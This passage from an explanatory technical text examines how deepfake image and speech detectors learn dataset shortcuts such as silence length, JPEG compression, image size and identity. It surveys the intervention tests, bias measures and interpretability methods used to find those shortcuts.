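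Removing silence from both training and test speech tended to lower the error on In-the-Wild. The drop shown in the table, from 18.26% to 15.08%, could be due to the choice of speakers, but in 11 of the 24 configurations the drop was too large for that explanation. Trimming raised the error on ASVspoof in every configuration, so a developer who looked only at that score would think trimming was a mistake.

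The cue also distorts comparisons between designs. Researchers rank the layers of such models to learn which ones carry evidence that speech is fake. With the method in the table, the first layer ranked sixth on untrimmed speech but last on trimmed speech, and the second dropped from fifth to tenth. Choosing another layer does not avoid the cue, because Elabid and Arar could predict the length of the opening silence about equally well from each of the twelve layers.

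Trimming did not remove all the silence. If a click or a breath comes before a pause, the program trims only up to that sound and keeps the pause, which happened more often in real recordings. A silence-only classifier trained after trimming still had an EER of about 33% to 36%. Stricter trimming removes more silence but may also remove quiet speech. The strictest setting cut more than half the length of a typical real recording. Anyone who repairs a collection should therefore rerun the trivial audit.

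### What the silence contains

The length of a silence depends on how somebody edited the recording, but its content may be better evidence of whether the speech is fake. Recorded silence usually contains faint background noise and microphone hiss, which Müller and colleagues argue a text-to-speech system is unlikely to imitate perfectly. In their view, a detector may legitimately use the content of silence, provided that its length is similar for real and fake speech. The ASVspoof organisers make the same distinction between length and content.

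Results from the replay task are some evidence that classifiers use the sound within silences as well as their length. Playing back a recording doesn't change the length of its pauses, yet the best systems of 2021 did notably worse on the hidden recordings without silence. They had probably been using something in the silence, such as the sound of the room or the loudspeaker. However, the program that cut out the silence also removed very short pieces of speech and joined up the rest. This made the recordings unlike anything the systems had trained on, which may also have contributed to the drop.

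But a recording's content can be a confound as much as its length, as the background noise in the Pitt recordings was. The zeros at the end of the 2019 simulated replays are also content, and they are a poor sign of an attack because a microphone in a real room seldom records exact zeros. If all the real speech in a collection comes from one studio, a detector can learn that studio's noise and treat it as a sign of real speech. It would then flag real recordings from anywhere else as fake.

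An attacker can also trim the silence or paste in a second of noise from a real room. The content of the silence is therefore useful as additional evidence when it is present, but a detector that needs it will fail on edited files. Worse, a detector trained on the 2019 data may treat missing silence as a sign of a fake and flag genuine recordings that somebody has trimmed.

A developer could test how well the content of the silence predicts the label by giving every recording the same length of silence and then training a detector on the silence alone. The 2019 data allow only a weak version of this test. The fakes typically have 0.05 seconds of opening silence, so cutting the real recordings to match leaves almost nothing to examine. A proper test would need synthetic speech in which the generator produced the pauses, and real speech from many rooms and microphones.

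## Testing a trained detector by changing one property at a time

To find out whether a detector uses a cue found in an audit, a tester changes the cue and checks whether the detector's score changes too.

The test compares two versions of the same item. If a tester scores one photograph as an uncompressed file and again as a JPEG, the subject, camera and lighting are identical, so only the compression can explain a different score. If the tester compared JPEGs with uncompressed files of other photographs, differences in subject, camera or lighting could also explain a difference in scores.

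The tester should apply the change to both real and fake items and check which way each class's scores move, because accuracy alone can hide the effect. Suppose a detector calls an image fake when its score is above 0.5, and compression lowers every score by 0.3. A fake that scored 0.7 now scores 0.4 and is wrongly called real, while a real photograph that scored 0.6 now scores 0.3 and is correctly called real. If the two cases are equally common, accuracy stays the same even though the detector responds strongly to compression.

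### JPEG compression in GenImage

The standard example for images is GenImage, a large public collection. Its real images are ImageNet photographs in JPEG format, and its fakes are PNG files from eight generators. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels, whereas PNG keeps every pixel exactly.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors trained on GenImage use this difference. They trained a separate ResNet-50 network on each generator's images, then compressed the test images. Accuracy fell steeply even at a quality factor of 95 out of 100, which is mild compression. Almost all the new errors were fakes that the networks classified as real.

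This result may have occurred because the networks learned to associate JPEG traces with real images, or because they learned to detect actual traces of image generation, which compression then erased. In the second case, it would be reasonable for a network to classify an image without those traces as real.

To decide between the two, Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs. They used uncompressed portraits from another collection, FFHQ, because GenImage's own photographs were already JPEGs. The table shows how many of the portraits were correctly classified as real by the network trained on Midjourney fakes.

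| Uncompressed | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

Real photographs have no generation traces, so compression can't have moved these scores towards "real" by erasing such traces. A network that had learned to associate JPEG traces with real images would produce this rise. The network must also have used other features, since it classified four in five of the photographs as real before any compression.

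Retraining provides evidence against the explanation that the network mistook fine texture in some photographs for generation traces, and that compression smoothed the texture away. For the retraining, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs with a quality factor of 96 and compressed the fakes to match. The original network for BigGAN, one of the eight generators, had classified every fake as real at quality 95, while the retrained one kept nearly all its accuracy down to quality 60. Compression had therefore left plenty of evidence in those fakes that the first network had not been using.

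For the other generators, compression probably also erases some evidence. The next table shows accuracy averaged over every pairing of training and test generator.

| Test images | Trained on original files | Trained on matched compression |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| JPEG 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| JPEG 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

Matching the compression helps at every level, but at quality 60 the average is still only 5 points above chance.

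Comparing results across image collections can suggest that a detector relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't prove it. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested DIRE, a detector that examines the difference between an image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Its average AUC was 99.7% when the real images were compressed photographs from COCO and 45.5% when they were uncompressed ones from RAISE. This suggests that DIRE relies on JPEG traces, but the two test sets also differ in subject and image size. Its AUC was only 53.4% with photographs from LSUN, which are also compressed, so compression is not the whole explanation.

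### Image size

GenImage's real and generated images also differ in size. Each generator produces images of one fixed size, from 128 × 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024 × 1024 for Midjourney, while the photographs vary and are mostly around 450 × 450. ResNet-50 receives every image at 224 × 224, but it can still detect the original size indirectly, because shrinking an image leaves traces that depend on how much it shrank.

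Grommelt and colleagues tested how well networks recognised photographs of different sizes. They had to use the networks retrained on matched compression, because the original networks recognised photographs of every size almost perfectly. The photographs were all JPEGs, and the original networks' use of that cue would have hidden any effect of size. A test for one cue can therefore come out negative just because the detector can use a stronger one.

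The retrained networks erred more often on photographs close in size to the fakes. The BigGAN network did well except on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, and the Midjourney network did worse on large ones. The network for Stable Diffusion, whose images are 512 × 512, showed no clear trend, but most of the photographs are about that size. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression test because small and large photographs may also differ in content. Resizing the same photographs would have been a proper intervention.

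Grommelt and colleagues then removed the differences in compression and size together. They trained the detectors on images from the three generators that produce 512 × 512 images and on photographs of similar size. All the images were compressed equally, and each subject had equal numbers of real and fake images. Average accuracy across all generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a vision transformer, although the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Because several things changed together, the gain of more than 11 points can't be credited to compression or size alone.

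Accuracy did fall where the old shortcut had helped. Networks trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which also generates 512 × 512 images. Part of their earlier accuracy on Wukong came from this shared image size rather than from generalisation to a new generator.

### Bias and lack of robustness

*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) turns this kind of test into a general procedure. The procedure distinguishes two ways a transformation, such as compression, can affect a detector. A detector lacks robustness if the transformation makes it less accurate, perhaps by destroying the evidence. It is biased if the transformation pushes scores systematically towards one class, which happens when real and fake training images were processed differently.

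Let C(x) be the detector's score for image x, from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), and let T<sub>l</sub>(x) be the image after a transformation at level l, such as JPEG compression at quality 80. The score shift is

Δ<sub>l</sub>(x) = C(T<sub>l</sub>(x)) − C(x).

A negative shift means that the image now looks more real to the detector. Write R<sub>l</sub> for the average shift over real images and F<sub>l</sub> for the average over fakes. The aggregated transformation sensitivity, or ATS, over n levels is

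ATS = (1/n) Σ<sub>l</sub> |R<sub>l</sub> + F<sub>l</sub>|.

The ATS ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose compression raises the average score of real images from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of fakes from 0.9 to 0.7. The shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, so the ATS at this compression level is 0. The detector has become less certain without favouring a class. If the average instead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 for real images and from 0.9 to 0.3 for fakes, the shifts add up to −0.9 and the ATS is 0.9.

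Ricker and colleagues tried the measure on three detectors whose training they controlled. Each detector consisted of CLIP with one trained layer on top, and its training set contained 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes. They trained detector A on photographs and fakes compressed at random levels, detector B on photographs compressed at quality 80 and uncompressed fakes, and detector C on the reverse.

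| Detector | Average shift, real | Average shift, fake | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both classes compressed at random | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| B: only photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| C: only fakes compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

Compression pushed scores towards "real" in detector B and towards "fake" in detector C. Reversing the imbalance in the training data reversed the shift, which is better evidence of a shortcut than any single detector can provide. A standard robustness test, which compresses all test images equally and reports accuracy, would have shown a similar drop in accuracy for B and C.

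The measure can still confuse bias with lost evidence. Ricker and colleagues assume that when evidence disappears, real and fake scores both move towards 0.5 by similar amounts. But a detector may look only for signs of generation and call everything else real. If compression erases those signs, fakes fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and real images stay at 0.1, for an ATS of 0.8 without any shortcut. The shifts for each class therefore matter more than the total:

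| Real images | Fakes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The detector ignores the property |
| Score rises | Score falls equally | The change erased evidence |
| Score falls | Score falls | The detector treats the property as a sign of "real" |
| Score rises | Score rises | The detector treats the property as a sign of "fake" |
| No change | Score falls | Erased evidence or a shortcut |

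The last row is ambiguous because real images that already score near 0 cannot score much lower. Grommelt's test worked partly because one in five uncompressed portraits did not score near 0.

### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues applied the procedure to six published detectors, using RAISE photographs and fakes generated from descriptions of those photographs. These are the results for JPEG compression at quality levels from 100 down to 10.

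| Detector | Average shift, real | Average shift, fake | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

UnivFD shifts both classes towards "real" at quality 90 and towards "fake" at quality 10, so its average shifts nearly cancel. Its ATS is still 0.151 because the formula takes the absolute value at each level.

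AIDE is the only one of the six whose scores for photographs fell strongly on average, and it resembles detector B. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE responds to JPEG because it relies on frequency patterns, which compression alters. Its training data are another possible cause, because they combine ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, as one part of GenImage does, and may have the same difference in format. The response differed between the full-size RAISE photographs and the reduced ones in the main test, so the exact ATS depends on the test images.

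AIDE's accuracy and AUC improved with compression. Uncompressed photographs scored 0.64 on average, so AIDE tended to classify them as fake. Saving them as JPEGs at quality 100 lowered their average to 0.14, while the average for fakes fell from 0.80 to 0.50. At quality 90, the average fake scored 0.14, so most compressed fakes would pass as real, which a tester looking only at accuracy would have missed.

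A detector that is insensitive to one format can still be sensitive to another. Saving photographs in WebP, a newer compressed format, at quality 90 raised DRCT's average score for them by 0.49, to 0.83. A newsroom using DRCT could therefore reject genuine pictures because a website had stored them as WebP. Ricker and colleagues suspect that the detectors had not seen WebP files in training. If so, an unfamiliar format can push scores towards one class even when the training data had no imbalance in that format, and a large ATS is not enough to identify its cause.

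Enlarging images tended to raise the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, and rotation affected all six detectors. Converting fakes to greyscale lowered SPAI's average score for them by 0.86. B-Free's developers generated its training fakes from real photographs to avoid such differences. It was the least sensitive to JPEG, but it was more sensitive on a second pair of datasets.

The procedure is easy to run because it needs only a detector's scores. For JPEG, 500 images per generator gave nearly the same ATS as 1,000, but with 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for AIDE was more than 0.2 wide. The procedure can't test for cues in the subject of a picture, because replacing the subject makes a different picture.

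### Biased test sets

A difference in format can distort a test even if the detector learned nothing from that difference. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined methods that never train on labelled real and fake images. One passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and rebuilds it. It then measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, on the theory that fakes change less.

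On 1,500 GenImage pictures, one version of this method seemed to benefit from compression. Its AUC rose from 74.0% on the original files to 76.2% after Zhou and Wang compressed them all to quality 50. They attribute the gain to the photographs already being JPEGs, which meant that further compression changed them less than it changed the fakes.

They then saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95 and repeated the test. The AUC now rose from 74.9% to 76.0%, half the earlier gain. Most of the remaining gain came from BigGAN, where the AUC rose from 87.9% to 97.9%. Both overall gains are small for a test of this size. The extra step also did not make the files fully equal, since the photographs had now gone through JPEG compression at least twice and the fakes once.

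The apparent benefit of compression also depended on the image network and on how Zhou and Wang prepared the images. When they replaced AlexNet with VGG-16, another older network, to measure the differences between images, the AUC fell under compression both before and after they equalised the formats. With AlexNet, it also fell when they cropped images at their original resolution instead of resizing them first. A tester therefore has to apply the change first and then run the detector's own preparation steps.

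### Interventions on speech

Speech researchers use the same kind of test, most simply by trimming silence. Rubio and colleagues instead added 4 seconds of silence or noise, either to the fakes alone or to both classes, and kept the threshold that had worked best on the unaltered recordings. They measured detection cost, which weights the two kinds of error and is lower for better detectors.

Rubio and colleagues compared two detectors trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. The first was trained with only artificial noise and distortion added to the recordings. Training for the second also included random trimming of silence and simulated rooms, background noise and codecs. The values after padding in this table are calculated from the relative changes they report for silence added at the start.

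| Training | Unaltered | Fakes padded | Both classes padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and distortion only | 0.004 | about 0.26 | about 0.26 |
| With trimming and other changes | 0.203 | about 0.30 | about 0.18 |

Padding the fake recordings increases the first detector's errors equally whether or not the real recordings are also padded, so almost all the new errors must be fakes that the detector now classifies as real. This is consistent with the detector having learned to associate long silences with real speech.

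Rubio and colleagues emphasise relative changes. The first detector's cost rises more than sixtyfold, while the second's rises by about half at most. Much of that contrast comes from the first detector's very low starting cost. Although the second detector depends less on silence, it still ends up with the higher cost when an attacker pads only the fakes.

It is also unclear how much speech remained after the padding. The detectors read about 4 seconds of sound, and Rubio and colleagues don't state whether they added the silence before or after cutting recordings to that length. Adding it before would have displaced nearly all the speech. The second detector's performance stayed fairly steady, which suggests that enough speech remained, unless the two detectors cut recordings differently.

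On the 2021 data, padding only the fakes raised the first detector's cost by 57%, but padding both classes lowered it by 20%. Data preparation had removed the opening silence from the real recordings in that edition, and padding restored it. As with AIDE, making the same change to both classes made a detector look better by restoring a cue it relied on.

Rubio and colleagues also use interventions to look for other causes of failure. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from both classes made every detector perform much worse, including those trained with trimming, and they conclude that the removed sound contained real evidence of synthesis. Telephone codecs worsened the two detectors' performance by similar proportions, which they interpret as domain shift. Neither result is conclusive, since detectors trained on the same recordings could share a shortcut that nobody has tested.

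### Planting a cue in the training data

Changing only the test data shows how an existing detector behaves. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) also changed the training data, in a framework that treats the detector as a black box. They introduced differences between the classes of an existing speech collection, in the training part, the test part or both. A detector that learns such a cue can look almost perfect if the cue marks fakes in both parts, but it can do worse than chance if the cue marks fakes in the training part and real speech in the test part.

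Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, develop the approach for spoofing detection and for speaker verification, the task of checking a person's identity by voice. Like the earlier work, it analyses the scores with a linear mixed-effects model. This is a regression that separates the effects a tester is interested in from variation between groups of recordings. A simple model of this type, for one detector, would be

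score = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>y + β<sub>2</sub>t + β<sub>3</sub>yt + u + ε,

where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real recording, and t is 1 if the tester has altered the recording. The term u is a random offset shared by all recordings of one speaker, and ε is the remaining variation. Without u, the model would treat a hundred recordings of one person as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

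The coefficients correspond to the score shifts in BIAS-ID. The alteration changes the scores of real recordings by β<sub>2</sub> and those of fakes by β<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>. If β<sub>2</sub> is zero and β<sub>3</sub> is not, only the fakes' scores change, which again could mean that the alteration erased evidence of fakery. A regression can also estimate the effects of several cues together and use the strength of each intervention, such as the level of added noise, as an input.

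A planted cue shows that a type of detector can learn a shortcut, but not that a published detector has learned one. It also lets us check the test. If the test can't identify a detector deliberately trained on a shortcut, a negative result for another detector is weak evidence that it hasn't learned one.

### Controls for an intervention test

Any edit may change more than the tester intends. *The Watermark Shortcut* tests detectors by removing watermarks from fakes and adding them to real recordings. Both edits require software to process and save the file again, which may change the detector's score on its own. A tester can control for this with a sham edit, which puts the file through the same steps without changing the watermark. The difference in score between the real edit and the sham edit is the effect of the watermark.

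A file's extension is a poor guide to whether the image has been JPEG-compressed. Grommelt and colleagues list a collection whose photographs are mostly JPEGs resaved as PNGs. Ricker and colleagues had to exclude one generator's images because the supposed PNGs turned out to be JPEGs.

| Test | Control it needs | How it misleads without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Compress fakes | Compress uncompressed photographs too | Erased traces look like a format shortcut |
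| Compress photographs | Check their history, and include some that the detector doubts | Scores barely move, and the detector seems unbiased |
| Change image size | Resize the same pictures and save them without compression | Differences in subject or compression look like an effect of size |
| Add or cut silence | Confirm that the detector still receives the same speech | Missing speech looks like reliance on silence |
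| Add or remove a watermark | Make a sham edit | Traces of processing look like an effect of the mark |
| Change both classes equally | Report the score shift for each class | A biased detector can appear to improve |
| Test for a weak cue | Remove or equalise stronger cues first | The stronger cue hides the weaker one |
| Compare two detectors | Give absolute as well as relative changes | A tiny starting error exaggerates the damage |

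## Searching for cues nobody has named

An intervention can only test a cue that somebody already suspects. When nobody suspects a particular cue, a tester can look for oddities in the classifier's explanations, errors or internal features. This search only produces candidates, which still need an intervention to confirm them.

### Heat maps and groups of heat maps

A heat map gives each pixel a score for its part in a prediction. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides up the output itself. It starts with the classifier's score f(x) and works backwards, layer by layer. If unit j has relevance R<sub>j</sub>, and unit i contributed z<sub>ij</sub> to it, then unit i receives

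R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>kj</sub>) R<sub>j</sub>,

where k runs over all the units that feed into j. For example, a unit with relevance 3 that received contributions of 4 and 2 passes back 2 and 1. The pixel scores therefore add up to f(x).

A few heat maps can easily miss a cue that only some images contain. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC had the source tag, so somebody who looked at ten random ones would see no tag about one time in ten. A cue in 1% of the pictures would escape a sample of 100 more than a third of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore group the heat maps by computer, in a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis:

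1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect some maps from each group and work out what the classifier was using.

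For horses, the procedure found four groups. Two corresponded to the tag, one in portrait and one in landscape pictures, presumably because the tag falls in a different place once the maps have the same shape. For aeroplanes, large gaps between the eigenvalues led the researchers to blue borders that their own preparation code had added. They had missed this cue when they earlier looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

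A heat map shows only where a cue is. If the map highlights a cheek, the detector may be using the skin texture, the lighting or traces of compression. A cue that covers the whole image has no specific location to highlight. Clustering the maps also works best when the classifier uses a shortcut on only some images of a class. If it uses the same shortcut on every fake, all the maps may fall into one group, and the shortcut won't stand out.

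### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with networks whose shortcuts they had planted. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or named dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same cue to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the marked class, they counted the network as using the shortcut. For a clean network, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

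They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. The table gives the average score for images containing the tag, first for the network that used the tag and then for the clean network.

| Heat-map method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
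| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. For dog breeds, the clean network's gradient maps were closer to the ideal than those of the network with the shortcut. A bright spot on a logo is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on the logo. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

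Someone who does not know the cue may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' maps on untagged images. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps differed. But a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and nothing in an untagged image would show that the cue is a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV starts with example images of a concept, such as stripes. It finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates these examples from other images, then measures how moving in that direction changes the score for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. Influence functions rank the training images by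 their effect on a prediction. They put more marked training images near the top for all three cues, but a person must choose a test image that contains the cue and recognise what the top images share.

In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings.

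| Participants saw | Clean, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Clean, warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the classifier with the shortcut. Participants without a warning rated that classifier one point lower when they saw heat maps or TCAV scores than when they saw only predictions, so the results are a little better for explanations than the paper's title suggests. But the lower rating was a median of 3, which is neutral and would not stop anyone from deploying the classifier.

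Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people fail to see it. They also criticised the similarity measure because it can make a useless method look excellent. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images, so the score probably depends on how the maps are prepared.

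Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 200 networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes, half with the shortcut and half without it. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested on whether it could tell which kind of network each explanation from the remaining 60 came from. On one dataset, 3dshapes, it was right for 99% to 100% of heat maps made with Integrated Gradients. It did about as well on images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the affected class, where a person could see nothing wrong. On the other dataset, dSprites, its accuracy on such images was 59% to 69%, with chance at 50%.

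These results show that a shortcut can change heat maps even for unrelated images, but not how to find an unknown cue. Each second classifier was trained and tested on networks with the same planted cue. To use the method on a real detector, a developer would first have to suspect a particular cue, then train many copies of the detector with and without it.

### Groups of errors

A tester can also start with the items that a classifier gets wrong. The tester runs the classifier on labelled items, represents each item by the internal features of the classifier or another network, clusters the items within each class, and compares the clusters' error rates. If the classifier fails unusually often on one cluster, the tester looks for something its members share or lack. The tester can also group items by a known property, such as source or generator, instead of clustering them. For example,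 the ASVspoof organisers split the 2021 results by the source of the real speech and found that the best system failed mainly on speech from the two voice conversion challenges.

To describe a group in words, a tester can use a model such as CLIP, which gives an image and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers. The tester compares many phrases with the failed images and with correctly classified images of the same class. Phrases that fit the failures much better, such as "on a beach" for cows, become candidate cues. A language model can suggest the phrases after reading captions of the images. With or without a language model, this method is unlikely to name a cue that captions rarely mention, such as a second round of JPEG compression.

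Some groups have high error rates by chance. Suppose a detector has a 5% error rate, and a tester divides 10,000 items into 250 clusters of 40. If the errors are unrelated to the clusters, about three or four clusters will have error rates of 15% or more. The tester should therefore use a group's description to collect new items and check whether the detector fails on them too.

A more basic problem is that the method needs the detector to make errors. If every fake in the test set has the cue and no real item does, a detector can rely on the cue without making a mistake. Steinmann and colleagues describe several methods that do not need errors. One clusters a network's outputs early in training, on the assumption that the network learns shortcuts first. Another trains a network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights, which amplifies its reliance on the shortcut, and then looks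 for groups of items that contradict the shortcut. This second method suits data with at most one spurious attribute. These approaches generally assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the legitimate cue, and they often need some items without the shortcut. If the legitimate cue is easier, the group they find may just be the hard cases.

### Probing for identity

A probe tests whether a network's internal features contain a piece of information that its task should not require. The tester freezes the network, takes its features for many items, and trains a small classifier to predict that information from them. Unlike the other methods, probing requires the tester to name the information, but it can be as broad as "who is in the picture", and the tester doesn't have to identify any visible mark.

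Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Identity Leakage*, used probes on detectors of swapped faces. A face-swapping program replaces the face in a source image with one from a target image, and the result usually resembles neither person exactly. The fakes in a collection therefore show slightly different faces from the real images. Dong and colleagues suspected that detectors learn which faces belong to which class and then misclassify images of new people because of their appearance.

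Dong and colleagues trained five standard networks on FaceForensics++, a collection of 720 original training videos and 3,600 fakes from five manipulation methods. The only training labels were "real" and "fake". They then trained a linear classifier on the networks' frozen features to identify the person shown. The classifier worked to varying degrees on FaceForensics++ and on two collections not used to train the detectors, Celeb-DF and the face-recognition set LFW, so the detectors' features contained information about identity.

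That does not show the detectors used it. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs may already distinguish faces, so a useful control would be to probe the same network before training it to detect fakes.

To measure the effect on predictions, Dong and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and separated the score into the parts that patches contribute alone and the part that depends on their combination. With f(N) for the score of the whole image, f(∅) for a blank one and f({i}) for an image showing only patch i, the combined part is

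I = f(N) − f(∅) − Σ<sub>i</sub> [f({i}) − f(∅)].

If a blank image scores 0.1, two patches score 0.2 and 0.3 on their own, and the whole image scores 0.9, then I = 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. Dong and colleagues use I as a proxy for identity because recognising a person usually depends on several parts of the face together. They ranked the images by I alone and computed the AUC.

| Network | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
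|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.53% | 46.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 89.77% | 47.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.58% | 49.47% |
| Xception | 97.32% | 47.23% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 94.87% | 44.43% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that identity helps on the familiar collection and misleads on the new one. But most of the Celeb-DF figures are so close to 50% that "useless" is a better description than "misleading". The quantity I also includes every other cue that depends on more than one patch, such as a mismatch in lighting between face and neck, or a seam around the face. The table shows that whatever the networks get from combining patches does not carry over to Celeb-DF, but it does not show that this information is identity.

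The proposed remedy focuses the detector on small areas of the image, which reveal less about the person's identity. Its first part, Multi-scale Facial Swap, makes extra training fakes by pasting part of a fake onto its source image, choosing a window where the two differ most. The new fake looks much like its source, and the location of the altered area is known. The second part, the Artifact Detection Module, learns to mark boxes that overlap this area, while the detector still classifies the whole image as real or fake. The table gives AUCs for ResNet-34 trained on FaceForensics++. DFDC-V2 is a harder dataset, and "augmentation" means random cropping, blur, noise and JPEG compression.

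| Training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.88% | 64.05% | 48.73% |
| Facial Swap | 98.70% | 76.35% | 59.97% |
| Augmentation | 99.74% | 80.07% | 62.46% |
| Augmentation and Facial Swap | 99.75% | 86.68% | 67.94% |
| All of these and the Artifact Detection Module | 99.70% | 91.15% | 71.49% |

The full method clearly generalises better, and a linear probe recovered less identity information from its features. But the largest single gain came from ordinary augmentation, which Dong and colleagues suggest may disrupt identity. Blur and compression rarely stop anyone from recognising a face, so augmentation may have helped mainly by hiding differences in processing. With Facial Swap, the real and fake images also share more of the same background and lighting. The gains therefore support the training method more strongly than the claim that detectors rely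 on identity. Comparing false positives across many real videos of each person would test that claim more directly. If a detector relies on identity, certain people should trigger false positives repeatedly, even when the camera and compression change.

### Concept scores and sparse autoencoders

A concept score can check dozens of named properties at once. Yoshii, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2025), in *Fair and Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos*, took 40 labels from CelebA, such as "bald" and "pale skin", and had Stable Diffusion generate 200 face images for each. As in TCAV, a linear classifier finds the direction v<sub>l</sub> in the detector's features that corresponds to concept l. The next step is to cluster the training frames, four clusters for real and four for fake, using the detector's features and the amount they change from one frame to the next. Each real cluster joins a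 fake cluster to form an "environment". If M<sub>k</sub> is the gradient of the detector's average loss in environment k, the Concept Sensitivity Score is

S<sub>l</sub> = Var<sub>k</sub>(v<sub>l</sub> · M<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>),

taken for the class most strongly associated with the concept. A high score means that the concept's link with the label varies between environments. If baldness goes with "fake" in some clusters but not in others, the link is probably spurious.

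But a link that is the same in every cluster gets a low score. If all the fakes in a collection showed bald men and none of the real videos did, the score could miss the confound because no cluster would be an exception. The 40 labels also describe only faces, so they don't cover compression, silence or watermarks.

Yoshii and colleagues use the score to choose which training examples to mix, and they compared the result with a version that used neither the concepts nor the sampling based on them. To measure fairness, they took the rate at which each group, defined by gender and race, was called fake, and reported the largest amount by which any group exceeded the overall rate. With the concepts, this gap was smaller on three of four test collections (0.18 against 0.25 on FaceForensics++), but on the fourth, DFD, it grew from 0.20 to 0.26. AUC was slightly lower on FaceForensics++ and DFDC,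 four points lower on DFD and one point higher on Celeb-DF. The concepts seem to capture something about demographic differences, but a modest change in fairness is indirect evidence that the highest-scoring concepts were real shortcuts. A better test would be to plant a concept in the data and check whether it scores highest.

A sparse autoencoder can search for concepts without a predefined list of them. It is a small network that converts the classifier's features into a larger set of units, most of them zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the original features from those units. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large unit values. A single unit often responds to one recognisable thing, so a person or a language model can look at the images that activate it most and propose a name. Units that strongly affect the predicted label but have names unrelated to the task are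 candidate shortcuts.

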